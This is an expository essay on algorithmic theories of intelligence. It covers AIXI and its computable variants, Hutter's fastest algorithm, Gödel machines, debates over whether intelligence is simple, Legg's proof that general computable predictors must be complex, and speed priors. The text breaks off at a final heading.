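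Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the length and time limits, provided a short enough proof shows that the program never overestimates its reward. This guarantee covers only the estimates that programs can justify, so AIXItl might pass over a program that chooses excellent actions but can't justify a high estimate in time. Such a program can always output an estimate of 0, which is never too high, but AIXItl will then rank any program with a positive estimate above it. A large neural network would probably have this problem, since nobody knows how to prove a useful minimum for its reward across all computable environments.

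Another difficulty, according to Hutter, is that AIXItl may follow a different program in each cycle, so each program has to be able to continue what another one started. He compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through, which is much harder than starting a new one.

Hutter expects AIXItl to approach AIXI as the three limits grow, but Wyeth and Hutter add that proving this depends on how strong the proof system is. To use computing time better, *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes an agent with a single deadline for the whole decision instead of a time limit for each program, which lets it try more programs. Both agents still need an exponential search, and Hutter thinks removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality will almost certainly be very difficult.

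### The fastest and shortest algorithm

Hutter did find a way to avoid such a factor for a different kind of task, one that can be stated exactly in advance. He started from a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a number, where anyone can check the answer by multiplying. *Levin search* runs all programs in parallel, gives each a share of the time equal to 2^(−length), and stops when one of them prints a correct answer. If the best program has 100 bits, Levin search takes up to 2^100 times as long as running that program and checking its answer.

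Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces most of this trial and error with proofs. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that is known to be correct, and divides its time between three jobs:

- It spends 10% of its time listing proofs and looking for any that show that some program solves the same problem within a stated time limit.
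- It spends 10% calculating what those time limits come to for the particular input.
- It spends 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until a run finishes.

The total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

where x is the input and t(x) is the proven time limit of any program that provably solves the problem. The numbers d and c depend on that program but not on the input. The factor of five comes from the doubling. The last run may be twice as long as necessary, and the earlier runs together take about as long again, which makes four. Spending only 80% of the time on these runs turns four into five.

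Matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers, shows how strong this result is. For tables with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and a cleverer one takes a multiple of n^2.81. In 2002 nobody knew how much faster a method could be. If a faster method with a quickly calculated time limit existed, and so did the required proof, Hutter's algorithm would come within a factor of about five of that limit for large enough tables, even if no human ever discovered the method.

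But how soon "eventually" comes depends on the constant c, which is about 40 × 2^(n+1) × n², where n is now the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, that is about 10^309 steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) compares the two bounds and notes that Levin's enormous constant multiplies the running time, while Hutter's c is added to it. This difference matters a great deal as inputs grow without limit, but not for any input that will ever exist. Computer scientists often ignore constants when they compare algorithms, and Hutter presents his result as a warning about this.

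The fastest program for a problem is therefore also among the shortest. Hutter's algorithm can take as its specification the shortest program that provably solves the problem, however slow. The combination is only a fixed number of bits longer than that program, yet it has the time bound above. Longer and more ingenious programs can therefore save only a limited number of steps. The restriction to provable programs is essential. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones.

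This result is weaker than it sounds on the question of whether intelligence has to be complex. The "limited number" of steps that a longer program saves can be 10^309, and for any problem of practical size, saving that many steps determines whether we get an answer.

### The Gödel machine

The proof searches in AIXItl and in Hutter's fastest algorithm never improve. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, puts the resulting slowdowns at typically far more than 10^1000 and proposes a program that could reduce them by rewriting itself.

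A *Gödel machine* starts with any ordinary problem-solving program, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about the environment, and what counts as success. The proof searcher looks for a proof that making a particular change to the code now would lead to more expected success than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, which can affect any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone would let the machine find a better change later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing to look.

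Small changes may be easy to justify. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shop closes. It has no time to find the best route, but it should be able to prove that leaving now is better than going hungry.

The machine can't use an improvement that it can't prove to be useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so some good changes may be permanently out of reach. Schmidhuber replies that humans couldn't do much with such changes either. That reply seems too quick, because people and companies often adopt improvements based on trials, without proving anything. The more practical problem is getting started, because nothing guarantees that the first proof searcher, which uses a form of Levin search, will find a useful proof within the machine's lifetime.

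### What the short definitions cost

| | Description | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | One line and a reference machine | No program can compute it |
| AIXItl | A fixed program and three limits | About t × 2^l steps per cycle, after an even longer set-up |
| Hutter's fastest algorithm | A fixed program and the problem | About five times the best provable time, plus a constant that can exceed 10^300 |
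| Gödel machine | An ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and axioms | Unknown until it finds a useful proof |

All four are short to write down but very hard to compute. The tradeoff is clearest in AIXItl, whose own length grows only with the logarithm of its three limits. Raising l from 100 to 200 makes AIXItl about one bit longer but multiplies the time for each action by 2^100.

These are the computing requirements of four particular designs, and they don't prove that every short program for intelligent behaviour must be slow. But they show what a designer gives up by leaving out everything specific to the task. Hutter accepts this, and although he disagrees in theory with researchers who think intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas, in practice he recommends building in special-purpose methods from the start, "probably many of them", to reduce computation.

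## The view that intelligence is simple at root

Hutter claims that ideal rational behaviour captures the essence of intelligence and has a short, exact description, though he expects any model of human intelligence to be messy. Other supporters of the view think that efficient intelligence, the kind a real computer could run, may also follow from a few principles. AIXI is much better evidence for Hutter's claim than for this broader idea.

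### Rich phenomena with short laws

Some things that look very complicated have short descriptions. One of Hutter's examples is the Mandelbrot set, which comes from the rule z → z² + c. The calculation starts from z = 0 and repeatedly squares z and adds a fixed number c. When c is 1, the results grow without limit (1, 2, 5, 26 and so on), and when c is −1, they alternate between −1 and 0. c can also be a complex number, which has two parts and so corresponds to a point on a flat surface. The Mandelbrot set consists of the points whose results stay within bounds. A program of a dozen lines can draw it, even though its edge shows new spirals and filaments however far you zoom in.

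Hutter's other main example is chemistry. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, takes up very little space on paper, yet the bonds that hold sugars, proteins and DNA together follow from it.

These examples show that something can look complicated and still have a short description, so Hutter's claim could be true. They don't make the claim likely, because they don't show how often short descriptions exist, and most million-digit strings that look complicated don't have one.

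The Mandelbrot set also suggests how a simple principle of intelligence could coexist with complex human minds. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) points out that the whole set can be described in very few bits, but a single swirl takes more because one also has to specify where to look. A human mind may be like the swirl. It is one product of one evolutionary history, so it could need a very long description even if a single line describes rational behaviour in general. The complexity of brains is therefore only weak evidence against Hutter's view.

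### Which traits follow from the equation

To argue that the claim is likely and not just possible, Hutter goes through the abilities people associate with intelligence and considers where each would come from in AIXI. He acknowledges that the equation contains only some of these abilities, that most "have to be emergent", and that he has proved only some of his claims.

| Trait | Status | Grounds |
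|---|---|---|
| Induction | Built in | The universal prior, and the removal of programs that no longer fit the history |
| Planning | Built in | The alternating maxima and sums |
| Memory | Built in | The whole history enters every decision |
| Prediction | Proved in part | Strong error limits for a passive predictor, weak ones for AIXI |
| Learning from a teacher | Proved in part | An argument that AIXI will make use of informative examples |
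| Logical reasoning | Expected | It should help to collect reward |
| Creativity | Expected | Creative people are often more successful |
| Self-awareness | Open | Hutter asks the question and doesn't answer it |

An AIXI rewarded for each correct prediction should predict about as well as Solomonoff induction. Hutter reports that he could prove only weak and limited results of this kind, which is surprising because Solomonoff induction is one of AIXI's components.

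Learning from a teacher is a more encouraging case, because AIXI can do it even though its equation only maximises reward. Suppose a teacher shows AIXI a thousand labelled photographs, then asks it to label new ones and pays a coin for each right answer. A program that uses the earlier labels to determine which answers earn coins can be much shorter than one that lists those answers separately. AIXI can therefore learn most of the task from the examples and needs only a few coins to find out that the examples matter.

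Many readers find logic the hardest case, since people often treat it as the core of intelligence. AIXI contains no rules of deduction. Hutter regards all knowledge of the world as uncertain, and deduction as reasoning with probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1. He thinks it would be very interesting to show that AIXI learns to reason logically because doing so increases its reward, but he has no proof.

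The argument for the expected traits is roughly that AIXI earns the most reward on average and that creativity or logic helps to earn reward, so AIXI will behave creatively and logically. This is plausible but not a proof, because AIXI is optimal only on average under its own weights, and a trait that helps in some environments may not raise that average. Orseau proved that AIXI eventually stops exploring, whereas the same reasoning applied to curiosity might have led someone to expect it to explore for as long as there was something valuable to find.

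Hutter suggests that self-awareness may only require an agent to have and use a model of itself, including its own algorithm. But AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI isn't computable, so none of the programs it considers can contain an exact model of AIXI.

The comparison with fractals is weakest here because nobody can run AIXI to see whether it turns out to be creative. Anyone who doubts that z → z² + c produces spirals can run it and look, and chemists can check the predictions of quantum electrodynamics against measurements. The short equation accounts for learning and planning, but whether it accounts for the rest of the list remains an open research question until someone proves more theorems.

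### The intelligibility of intelligence

Hutter's claim concerns an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, ask about agents that someone could build. They define the "intelligibility of intelligence" as the extent to which a few basic principles, like those of physics, are enough to derive *efficient* programs for general intelligence. The alternative is that such programs must be a collection of special-case solutions, like the blades of a Swiss army knife.

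Salamon and colleagues illustrate the optimistic end of the scale with a quote from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who said that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". They take this to mean that a compact theory, comparable to special relativity, could express the critical parts of intelligence, and that the Manhattan Project's share, the engineering, would follow the conceptual breakthroughs. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978 and reads it as resigned, since McCarthy was admitting how much was still missing.

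McCarthy's later views only partly fit the idea of a compact theory. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) denies that intelligence is a single thing. It says that intelligence "involves mechanisms", some of which researchers understand and some of which they don't, which implies a separate idea for each mechanism rather than one principle. McCarthy did expect ideas to matter more than hardware, because he thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough if people knew how to program them.

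Salamon and colleagues care about the question because many forecasts depend on it. If intelligence is highly intelligible, they expect human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, and so with little warning. Neuroscience would let people build brain-inspired AI before anyone could copy a whole brain neuron by neuron. Superhuman AIs would be much better than people at designing still better AIs, so progress might be sudden once it passed the human level. People might also design systems transparent enough to be demonstrably safe. If intelligence is not very intelligible, progress should be gradual, with developers relying on black boxes and tricks borrowed from the brain, and the resulting systems should be too complicated to prove safe.

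Large language models don't fit either forecast neatly. They are black boxes, and they improved largely through more data and hardware, which fits the pessimistic forecast. But they were produced by a fairly short training procedure, not assembled from thousands of hand-made tricks. Salamon and colleagues' scale has no obvious place for a simple procedure that produces an unintelligible system.

### The evidence for efficient simplicity

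Salamon and colleagues come closest to AIXI when they discuss universal learning algorithms. Given infinite computing power and endless data, such an algorithm predicts any source at least as well as any computable predictor, and it fits "easily in 100 lines of Python". They take this as a sign of at least some intelligible structure, but say it doesn't show whether equally general algorithms can run on realistic hardware, or whether those would be simple.

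The best reason to hope that intelligence is simple at root comes from the history of computers. Turing showed that one machine can imitate every other, but his theory doesn't establish how much time, memory or code the imitation needs. In practice, fairly simple general-purpose designs handle an enormous variety of tasks, even though useful computing could have required a different machine for each job. Universal learning might become practical in the same way, but one success with hardware is weak evidence that learning will follow.

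The *no free lunch theorems* limit what any general learner can do. Suppose someone has seen thirty 1s in a row and every possible continuation is equally likely. Half of the continuations start with 1 and half with 0, so no method of prediction does better than guessing. One learner can beat another only if its assumptions suit the world it is in. AIXI avoids this limit because its prior gives more weight to worlds with short programs. Salamon and colleagues conclude that general intelligence makes sense only if the tasks it handles share some general regularity. So part of a simple agent's success may be due to the world rather than the agent.

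The rest of Salamon and colleagues' evidence is mixed. They suggest that if intelligence were a heap of unrelated tricks, no simple mutation could raise it much, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book produces the numbers in the second half. On the whole, they read the evidence from animal brains as favouring simple principles. In human culture, the scientific method and markets made whole communities more capable, but so did narrower advances such as potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals. AI had advanced both through general ideas, such as networks for reasoning about probabilities, and through special-purpose ones, such as Google's method for ranking web pages. They conclude that the evidence "weakly" favours intelligibility and call it extremely preliminary.

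### How short a program for intelligence could be

While working on the question, Salamon tried to get a number. In December 2010, Salamon posted a request for help on the discussion forum LessWrong, defining a function, k(x, y), as the length of the shortest program that achieves a Legg-Hutter intelligence of at least x when it may run for at most y steps.

For a fixed x, k can only fall or stay level as y grows, because a program that works within a given number of steps also works within a larger number. AIXI and its variants concern k when y has no limit, while the intelligibility of intelligence concerns k when y is a number of steps that a real computer could carry out. These cases are easy to confuse, but k could be very low in the first and extremely high in the second.

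Salamon conjectured that even high scores need only a "pretty small" program, for any score x that a computable agent can reach, and a crude search shows why. A program can list policies as finite tables and estimate each table's score by running more and more environments for longer and longer. If the score counts rewards as they arrive, even from environments that later stop responding, these estimates never fall. Once a table's estimate passes x, the program stops searching and follows that table. Its length is a fixed amount for the search plus the bits needed to write down x. A target within 2^(−n) of the maximum takes about n bits to write down, so this program must grow as the target approaches AIXI's score. Shane Legg proved that a related growth is unavoidable for computable predictors.

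The replies to Salamon gave rough sizes for programs related to AIXI:

- One put AIXItl at about a page of code.
- Another put it at about 300 lines, plus whatever it takes to express ordinary mathematical operations on the reference machine.
- A third reported that MC-AIXI, a working program based on a much-reduced version of AIXI, compiled to 3 megabytes, nearly all of it libraries for fast arithmetic.

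Nobody had counted the bits on a particular reference machine. The figures also belong to different points on the curve. AIXItl is short but too slow to be practical, while MC-AIXI runs on an ordinary computer but can learn only simple patterns, so its x is much lower. x also depends on the reference machine, since *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely relative to that choice.

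In a LessWrong discussion the following year, someone proposed a different way to set an upper limit. A program could list all programs, ask each one hard questions, and keep the first that answered well. This program would probably need less than a megabyte, so the shortest description of a superintelligence would be no longer than that. Another contributor objected that the search would also accept tables that happened to contain the right answers. The search by Legg-Hutter score avoids lucky guesses on a short test, but it still finds a table. It shows that a high-scoring program can have a short description, which is a weaker claim than most people mean when they call intelligence simple.

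### A recent restatement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superintelligence with present methods would probably kill everyone. Its online supplement *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* gives four reasons to think that people could someday understand intelligence well enough to do better.

Four arguments support this view. First, claims that something is beyond understanding have a very bad record. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin believed that living things depended on a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. Second, intelligence shows regularity. Bee brains are specialised for hives, but humans with roughly the same genes made hand axes and later designed nuclear reactors, without growing a special brain region for reactors. Third, human thinking has a structure that science hasn't yet described. Some people with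 amnesia keep telling the same joke word for word, which suggests a stable calculation that someone could in principle trace. Fourth, there has been real progress, and Yudkowsky and Soares count the universal prior as part of it. The universal prior measures simplicity by program length, which gives an exact sense in which "My neighbour is a witch" is no simpler than the equations of electromagnetism, even though it sounds simpler.

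Proponents of this view concede that a large language model may have no description that is both complete and short, since the same behaviour could arise from machinery in many different parts of the model. They compare it to a burning log, because people understand what fire is even though nobody can predict each ember.

These are good reasons to think that people can understand intelligence, but it could be understandable without being simple. Kelvin was wrong about life, but biologists replaced the vital principle with thousands of kinds of protein, each with its own job, rather than with one equation. The step from hand axes to reactors does count against a separate mechanism for every task, but it fits a few dozen versatile mechanisms as well as it fits one short principle. Only the point about the universal prior supports simplicity directly, and it concerns how to weigh hypotheses,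 not how to find good ones quickly.

### A specification is not a method

The main objection to this view is that AIXI defines the best action without providing a usable way to find it. Shannon's exhaustive search "solves" chess in the same sense, since it defines perfect play but doesn't help a player choose a move in practice.

An answer that is long and hard to find can also have a short description. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. The known proofs are long and rely on computers to check hundreds of cases. Yet a short program could list every possible proof in order of length and print the first one that establishes the theorem, so the proof it prints has a low Kolmogorov complexity. The same method works for any problem with a short statement whose solutions a program can recognise, because the description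 of the answer needs little more than the problem statement and a search procedure.

Some short definitions don't even come with a search that finishes. The *busy beaver* number for n is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with n states can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. For two states the number is 6, and for five it is 47,176,870. No program can compute it for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any such machine ever stops by running it for the busy beaver number of steps. Yudkowsky doubts that even an endlessly growing civilisation would ever agree on the value for 100 states.

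McCarthy argues that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people at a task, its designers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. By this standard, the enormous amount of computation AIXI needs is a measure of how much about intelligence is missing from its equation.

### Whether there is one thing to approximate

Supporters reply that a definition nobody can run may still be a necessary first step. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that anyone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly can't solve it with less. Its example is Edgar Allan Poe, who argued correctly in 1836 that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside, but who also thought that no pure machine could play chess. Poe was missing the idea of a search tree, and a faster machine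 wouldn't have helped him. On this argument, AIXI shows that there is one well-defined thing for intelligent machines to approximate, as the search tree did for chess programs.

The chess example is good because the definition did lead to a method. Programmers cut the search off after a few moves and estimated how good the resulting positions were. Even a shallow search is useful, since it considers every legal reply for the next few turns.

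Cutting AIXI down in the same way loses far more. The number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so a computer can try only very short ones, and those are much too short to hold a rule that recognises a face. AIXI's definition doesn't help with finding the useful long programs without trying all the others.

The target is also less definite than in chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Supporters usually answer worries about the choice of reference machine by pointing out that different versions of Solomonoff induction converge as data accumulate, and worries about computability by pointing to computable approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) argues that these answers conflict, because the computable approximations don't always converge. Two engineers could each approximate the ideal and still disagree, however much data they collected. Leike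 and Hutter show that a computer can approach a version of AIXI that accepts nearly optimal actions, but their result doesn't establish how long a useful approximation would take.

Hutter complains that many researchers had come to accept that general intelligence can't be formally defined even in principle, and AIXI is a strong counterexample. It also separates learning from planning and lets researchers prove where each one fails. But none of this shows whether efficient intelligence is simple, and Hutter's own comparison with chemistry suggests why. Chemists have had the short underlying law for decades, but they can solve its equations exactly for only the simplest systems. For everything else, they rely on a large collection of approximations, rules of thumb and measured values, which differ for metals, drugs and plastics.

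## The view that any powerful computable agent must be complex

AIXI has a short definition, but this leaves open whether an agent that a computer can run could be both very general and short. Shane Legg, who devised the intelligence measure with Hutter, answered part of this question in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He proved that a computable predictor can learn every sequence up to a given Kolmogorov complexity only if the predictor is about that complex itself, and concluded that "only very complex algorithms can be truly powerful predictors". A lemma in the same paper greatly weakens the practical force of this conclusion, because it shows that the sequences that make complexity necessary are ones that nobody could ever compute.

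### A sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong

Legg's predictors are programs that read a finite string of 0s and 1s and always stop with a guess about the next digit. There is no fixed limit on how long they can run or how many digits they can read. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point, even if nobody knows when that point comes. This is a generous standard, so it means more when a predictor can't meet it.

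Some short predictors learn very complex sequences. "Always guess 0" learns any sequence that starts with a million coin flips and continues with 0s forever. A slightly longer program that looks for repetition learns a sequence that repeats the same million coin flips forever, although the shortest program that prints this sequence is almost certainly about a million bits long. These examples raise the question of whether some short program could learn every sequence.

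A simple computable rule can't predict every simple sequence. For example, the rule "repeat the last digit, starting with 0" is always wrong about the sequence made by taking the opposite of each of its guesses. The rule first guesses 0, so the first digit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second digit is 0, and so on. The resulting sequence, 101010…, is also very simple.

Another rule, "guess the opposite of the last digit, starting with 1", gets 101010… entirely right. But it is always wrong on 000000…, which the repeating rule gets right. The obvious remedy is to combine the two rules by following whichever has made fewer mistakes so far, and the repeating rule if they are level. The combination is always wrong on 11001100…:

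| Digit | Repeating rule | Alternating rule | Mistakes so far | Combined guess | Actual digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3rd | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4th | 0 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the fourth digit the rules are level again, and the pattern repeats.

The same construction works for every computable predictor. A program that prints the opposite of each guess consists of the predictor and a few fixed instructions for running it, flipping its answer and repeating. The program is longer than the predictor by a constant number of bits, however good the predictor is. Random guessing doesn't help much, because the program can compute the predictor's probabilities and print whichever digit has the lower one, which leaves the predictor about as accurate as a coin flip.

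Philosophers know this as a *diagonal argument*. Hilary Putnam used one in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's logic of induction. Putnam took that logic to be an attempt to specify a "universal learning machine", according to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018). Legg credits the statistician Philip Dawid with a version that predates his own. Legg adds a comparison of lengths, which turns the impossibility into a statement about complexity.

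### How long a general predictor has to be

Suppose the fixed instructions take 200 bits. Any predictor of up to 800 bits then fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,000, so a predictor that learns every such sequence must be longer than 800 bits. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have at least n − c bits, where c is a constant that is negligible when n is large. The same bound holds if the predictor only has to be right most of the time, rather than eventually stop making mistakes, because it gets every digit of the flipped sequence wrong.

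Legg also shows that slightly more than n bits are enough. A predictor could run all programs of at most n bits and predict from one that has matched the sequence so far, but some of these programs stop printing after a few digits, and no general procedure can identify them. Legg therefore writes into the predictor a single number, h, which is how many of the programs go on printing forever.

To guess the next digit after seeing k digits, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 digits. It then picks one whose first k digits match those seen and guesses that program's next digit. Early on, the h programs may include some that will later stop printing. There are only finitely many of those, so they have all stopped once k is large enough. From then on, the h programs are exactly the ones that print forever, and one of them generates the sequence. Since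 h is less than 2^(n+1), writing it down takes about n bits, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of n.

For n = 1,000, nearly all of this predictor's length is a single number of about 300 decimal digits. The predictor contains no knowledge of faces or grammar, and its parts hardly interact. The theorem is about description length, so it doesn't imply that a general predictor needs much internal organisation.

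Legg then proves that, for every n, there is a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although a program only slightly longer than n bits prints it. The table above illustrates the idea with two rules that are each wrong on every other digit of 11001100…, so neither ever learns it. Legg combines all the predictors shorter than n bits in the same way, always following one with the fewest mistakes so far, and makes each digit of the sequence the opposite of the combination's guess. At each digit, a predictor with the fewest mistakes therefore makes another, so every predictor in the combination makes mistakes forever.

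### Why Solomonoff induction escapes

Solomonoff induction has a short definition and learns to predict every computable sequence. Legg's theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't computable. A program can print the opposite of a guess only after obtaining the guess, and no program can finish calculating Solomonoff's probabilities or determine how close its current approximation is.

Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that this escape is of little use to anyone who has to make a prediction, because they must at some point stop improving the approximation and act on it. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence. If no computable rule does, it is misleading to describe the method as something a computer can carry out. The problem recurs if the predictor is given a halting oracle,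 since a program with the same oracle can print the opposite of the predictor's guesses.

Favouring worlds with short programs gets a learner around the no free lunch theorems but not around the diagonal argument, which still applies when every world has a program. The program that defeats a short predictor is itself short. Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method we can run depends on restrictive assumptions, and that thinking hard about those assumptions is better than trying to approximate universal prediction.

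*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) also shows a tension between a learner's generality and its computability. If a learner averages over a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, its total error is at most about the number of bits needed to describe that hypothesis. This guarantee is strong, but a list of every computable hypothesis makes the learner incomputable, and a shorter list may leave out the true one.

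Legg extends the theorem to *reinforcement learners*, programs that learn from reward as AIXI does, arguing that they must predict which actions will earn reward. Suppose the two buttons on the box stand for 0 and 1, and a coin drops whenever a press matches the next digit of a hidden sequence. If, for any hidden sequence of complexity up to n, an agent collects every coin from some point on, a few extra instructions can turn its presses into guesses and make it one of Legg's predictors. The agent must therefore also have a complexity of about n bits. AIXI avoids this requirement only because it is incomputable.

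### Predictors that nobody can prove to work

Legg also finds a limit on what can be proved about general predictors. For any consistent set of axioms rich enough to state that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n, there is a value of n beyond which the axioms cannot prove any such statement, although infinitely many of them are true.

The proof uses a hypothetical program that goes through all possible proofs in order. It stops at the first one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million, and prints that predictor. The program contains the axioms, the search instructions and the number one million, which takes only about 20 bits. It might have 1,000 bits in all. But by Legg's theorem, the predictor's complexity is close to a million, and a 1,000-bit program can't print anything that complex. The search therefore never ends,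 which means no such proof exists.

Legg estimates that, for reasonable axioms and reference machines, the limit is around n = 1,000 bits, which is only about 125 typed characters. For n above the limit, one of the possible values of h gives a predictor that works, but we can't prove from the axioms which value it is.

Legg infers that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, but this doesn't follow for every useful kind of generality. The result rules out proofs that a program learns *every* sequence up to some complexity. Proofs about narrower classes are still possible, and Legg gives one.

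### Sequences that take too long to compute

A single short program learns every sequence whose nth digit some program can print in fewer than 2^n steps, at least from some digit onwards. After seeing n digits, Legg's program does the following:

1. It runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps.
2. It keeps the programs that have printed the n digits seen so far and at least one more.
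3. It takes the first of these in a fixed order, with shorter programs before longer ones, and guesses that program's next digit. If there are none, it guesses 1.

Once n is large enough, the programs it keeps always include a fast one that generates the sequence. The mistakes eventually stop, because only finitely many programs come earlier in the order and each can cause at most one more mistake. Once a program has printed a wrong digit, it never matches the sequence again.

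This predictor has the same length whether the sequence has a complexity of ten or ten million. Legg notes that the argument also works with limits that grow faster than 2^n, such as 2^(2^n), which allows about 10^308 steps for the tenth digit. The predictor only needs to contain a program that calculates the limit. So a sequence requires a long predictor only if computing it repeatedly exceeds every time limit that a short program can specify. Legg calls such sequences "practically impossible to compute". AIXItl can similarly be short because its time limit excludes slow programs.

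The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations in its history, and 2^n exceeds that number when n is about 400. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard therefore thinks it reasonable to treat Legg's program as an elegant universal predictor for the physical world, since it can learn any sequence that our universe could generate.

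This seems right, and it means that Legg's theorem gives no reason to expect a general agent in our universe to need a long description. But the argument doesn't provide a usable agent. To guess the fiftieth digit, Legg's program runs about 2^50 programs for 2^50 steps each, or about 10^30 steps in total. The total quadruples with each further digit and passes Lloyd's limit at about the 200th. Hibbard accepts that the program needs too much computing time to run in our universe, and leaves open whether an efficient program could learn as much. As with AIXI and RSA, Legg's program would eventually learn to predict encrypted digits, because a computer can produce them quickly, but nobody knows a practical program that can predict the digits of a good cipher.

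### Whether the theorem rules out a high score for a short program

Salamon conjectured that a fairly short program could reach a high Legg-Hutter intelligence if it could run for long enough. Legg's theorem seems to imply the opposite. Legg doesn't discuss Legg-Hutter intelligence in his paper, and the comparison that follows is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

A predictor misses Legg's standard if it fails on even one sequence of complexity up to n, whereas a Legg-Hutter score is a weighted sum of an agent's performance across worlds. If the extra instructions take 200 bits, the theorem guarantees that a 1,000-bit agent fails in some world of about 1,200 bits. That world has a weight of about 2^(−1200), or 10^(−361), so failing there barely changes the score.

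Worlds more complex than this together have much more weight, because there are so many of them. But the theorem doesn't show that a short agent fails in most of them, and a complex world needn't be difficult. Legg and Hutter give the example of a world with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weight worlds by complexity rather than difficulty, so a short agent can do well in many complex worlds.

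The standards also measure different parts of an agent's performance. Legg ignores any finite number of mistakes and considers only what happens afterwards. The Legg-Hutter score limits the total reward in each world to 1, so rewards after a sufficiently distant cycle can hardly affect it. The agent that nearly reaches the maximum score by following a huge table fails by Legg's standard, because after the table runs out it can match only sequences that end in a single repeated digit.

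So there is no contradiction, even about length. The search through tables that supports Salamon's conjecture also needs more bits as its target approaches the maximum. By either standard, an agent needs more and more bits to approach the maximum score, but it may need few to score slightly below it.

However, the weights that remove the conflict also make a high score less impressive. If the shortest description of the rules of chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect play in that world can add at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score. An agent could lose every game of chess and still score extremely close to the maximum. The short program that Salamon had in mind may therefore lack many abilities people would expect of a powerful agent.

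### Penalising running time

One response is to change the prior so that very slow sequences, which cause the trouble, count for less. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a prior, the *speed prior*, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He postulated that the total weight of everything a computer can't produce within t steps should be inversely proportional to t. Objects that take more than a million steps would then share about a millionth of the weight. In *The New AI* (2003), he based the idea on the assumption that a computation generates the observed data themselves. He acknowledged that this is more radical than Solomonoff's assumption, which requires only the probabilities of the data to be computable.

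Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study Schmidhuber's prior and a simpler variant of their own:

S(x) = Σ_{p prints x} 2^(−length(p)) / time(p, x)

Here x is a string of digits, and time(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print it. Doubling the running time therefore halves a program's weight, as does adding one bit. Suppose a 100-bit program takes 1,000 steps to print some string, and a 105-bit program takes 10. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one under the universal prior, but the longer one has about three times the weight of the shorter under the speed prior.

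Both speed priors are computable, meaning that a program can calculate them to any chosen accuracy and then stop. They also predict well on any sequence that some program generates in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. On such a sequence, the total number of mistakes grows at most with the logarithm of the length, so going from a thousand digits to a million roughly doubles the limit on mistakes. Filan and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for their variant when the source involves chance. It is still not known whether Schmidhuber's original has one.

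So a one-line definition can be both general and computable if we give up on very slow worlds. This is good evidence against the idea that computability alone forces complexity. The drawback is again time, since the known method for Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time in the worst case, and the one for the variant takes doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n).

Filan and colleagues use the diagonal argument again to show that neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, a program could also print the opposite of its predictions in polynomial time. The prior would then be wrong on every digit of a sequence on which it can make only logarithmically many mistakes. For Schmidhuber's version, however, the predictions for a sequence can be calculated in polynomial time if the sequence can be generated in polynomial time.

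### Longer or slower

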